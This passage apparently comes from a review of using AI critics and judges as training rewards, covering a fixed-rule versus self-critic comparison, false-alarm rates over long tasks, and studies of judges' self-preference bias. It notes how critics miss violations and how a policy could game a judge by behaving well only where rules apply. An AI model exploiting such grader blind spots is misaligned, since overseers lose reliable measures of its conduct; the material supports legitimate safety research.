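*RLVP* (2026) directly compared a fixed rule with a self-critic, which was the same model as the policy. It tested whether agents followed rules of conduct, such as reading a file before overwriting it, so it is the closest of these experiments to a safety test. The self-critic detected obvious violations but missed nearly all those that required keeping track of earlier actions, even when it was given the rules. Larger critics missed them too.

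The critic failed as a reward even where it caught every violation. In a setting where every attempt at the task failed, a penalty based on the fixed rule worked in every run, while the same penalty based on the critic's verdicts had no effect. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so changes in the critic during training weren't the cause. *RLVP* attributes the failure to the critic's false-alarm rate of about 6%.

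That is surprising, because Rad and colleagues' model predicts that a judge with so few errors should work almost as well as a perfect one. A possible explanation is that false alarms add up over a long task. If the 6% false-alarm rate applies to each step separately, a faultless 20-step attempt has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm. A safety grader for agents may therefore need a very low false-alarm rate as well as a low false-pass rate.

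Rules also work only for behaviour that a program can check. A program can check whether an agent opened a forbidden file, but not whether its advice is manipulative. *RLVP* found that the self-critic was a poor reward even where nobody could easily write a rule, so it could not simply replace the missing rules. A rule also always covers the same kinds of behaviour, whereas a random audit can check any answer. A policy could learn to behave well where the rule applies and keep giving answers that the judge overrates everywhere else.

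### Reducing self-preference

The last remedy, changing the judge's prompt, has not been tested in training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* to reduce judges' preference for their own answers. They had 20 models answer 100 ordinary questions, such as how to clean a showerhead, and used two other models to find pairs of answers of about equal quality. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer both when it was shown first and when it was shown second, then subtracted how often the judge chose an arbitrarily designated answer from a pair written by other models.

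Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed almost no preference. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most, by 31 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others by 23 points. Applying the same correction to every judge would therefore make some of them worse.

Yang and colleagues then had four of the self-favouring models choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. The idea is that a familiar style can easily sway a single overall verdict but has less influence on a narrower judgement, such as which answer is more accurate. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, and the models remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. The extra questions add computation to each verdict.

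Most of the bias remained. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, to about 9 points, so the other three models' bias fell by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the paper calculated the overall figure. The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because the paper says the original method scored each answer separately, but its starting figures match those from a direct choice between two answers.

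Asking the judge to reason before choosing sometimes slightly increased the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found the opposite on tasks with known answers. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-32B got wrong and its rival got right, Qwen chose its own answer 71% of the time without reasoning and 56% of the time with reasoning. A related model trained to reason at length chose its own answer 35% of the time, using about 800 tokens per verdict. The results may differ because reasoning can uncover a mistake in a wrong answer, but when both answers are equally good, the judge may only produce arguments for the one it already prefers.

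Reducing self-preference would matter mainly when training compares a model's answers with another model's, because a judge that favours its own answers could reject a safer one from the other model. It would matter less for a method like SDGO, which shows the model only its own answers.
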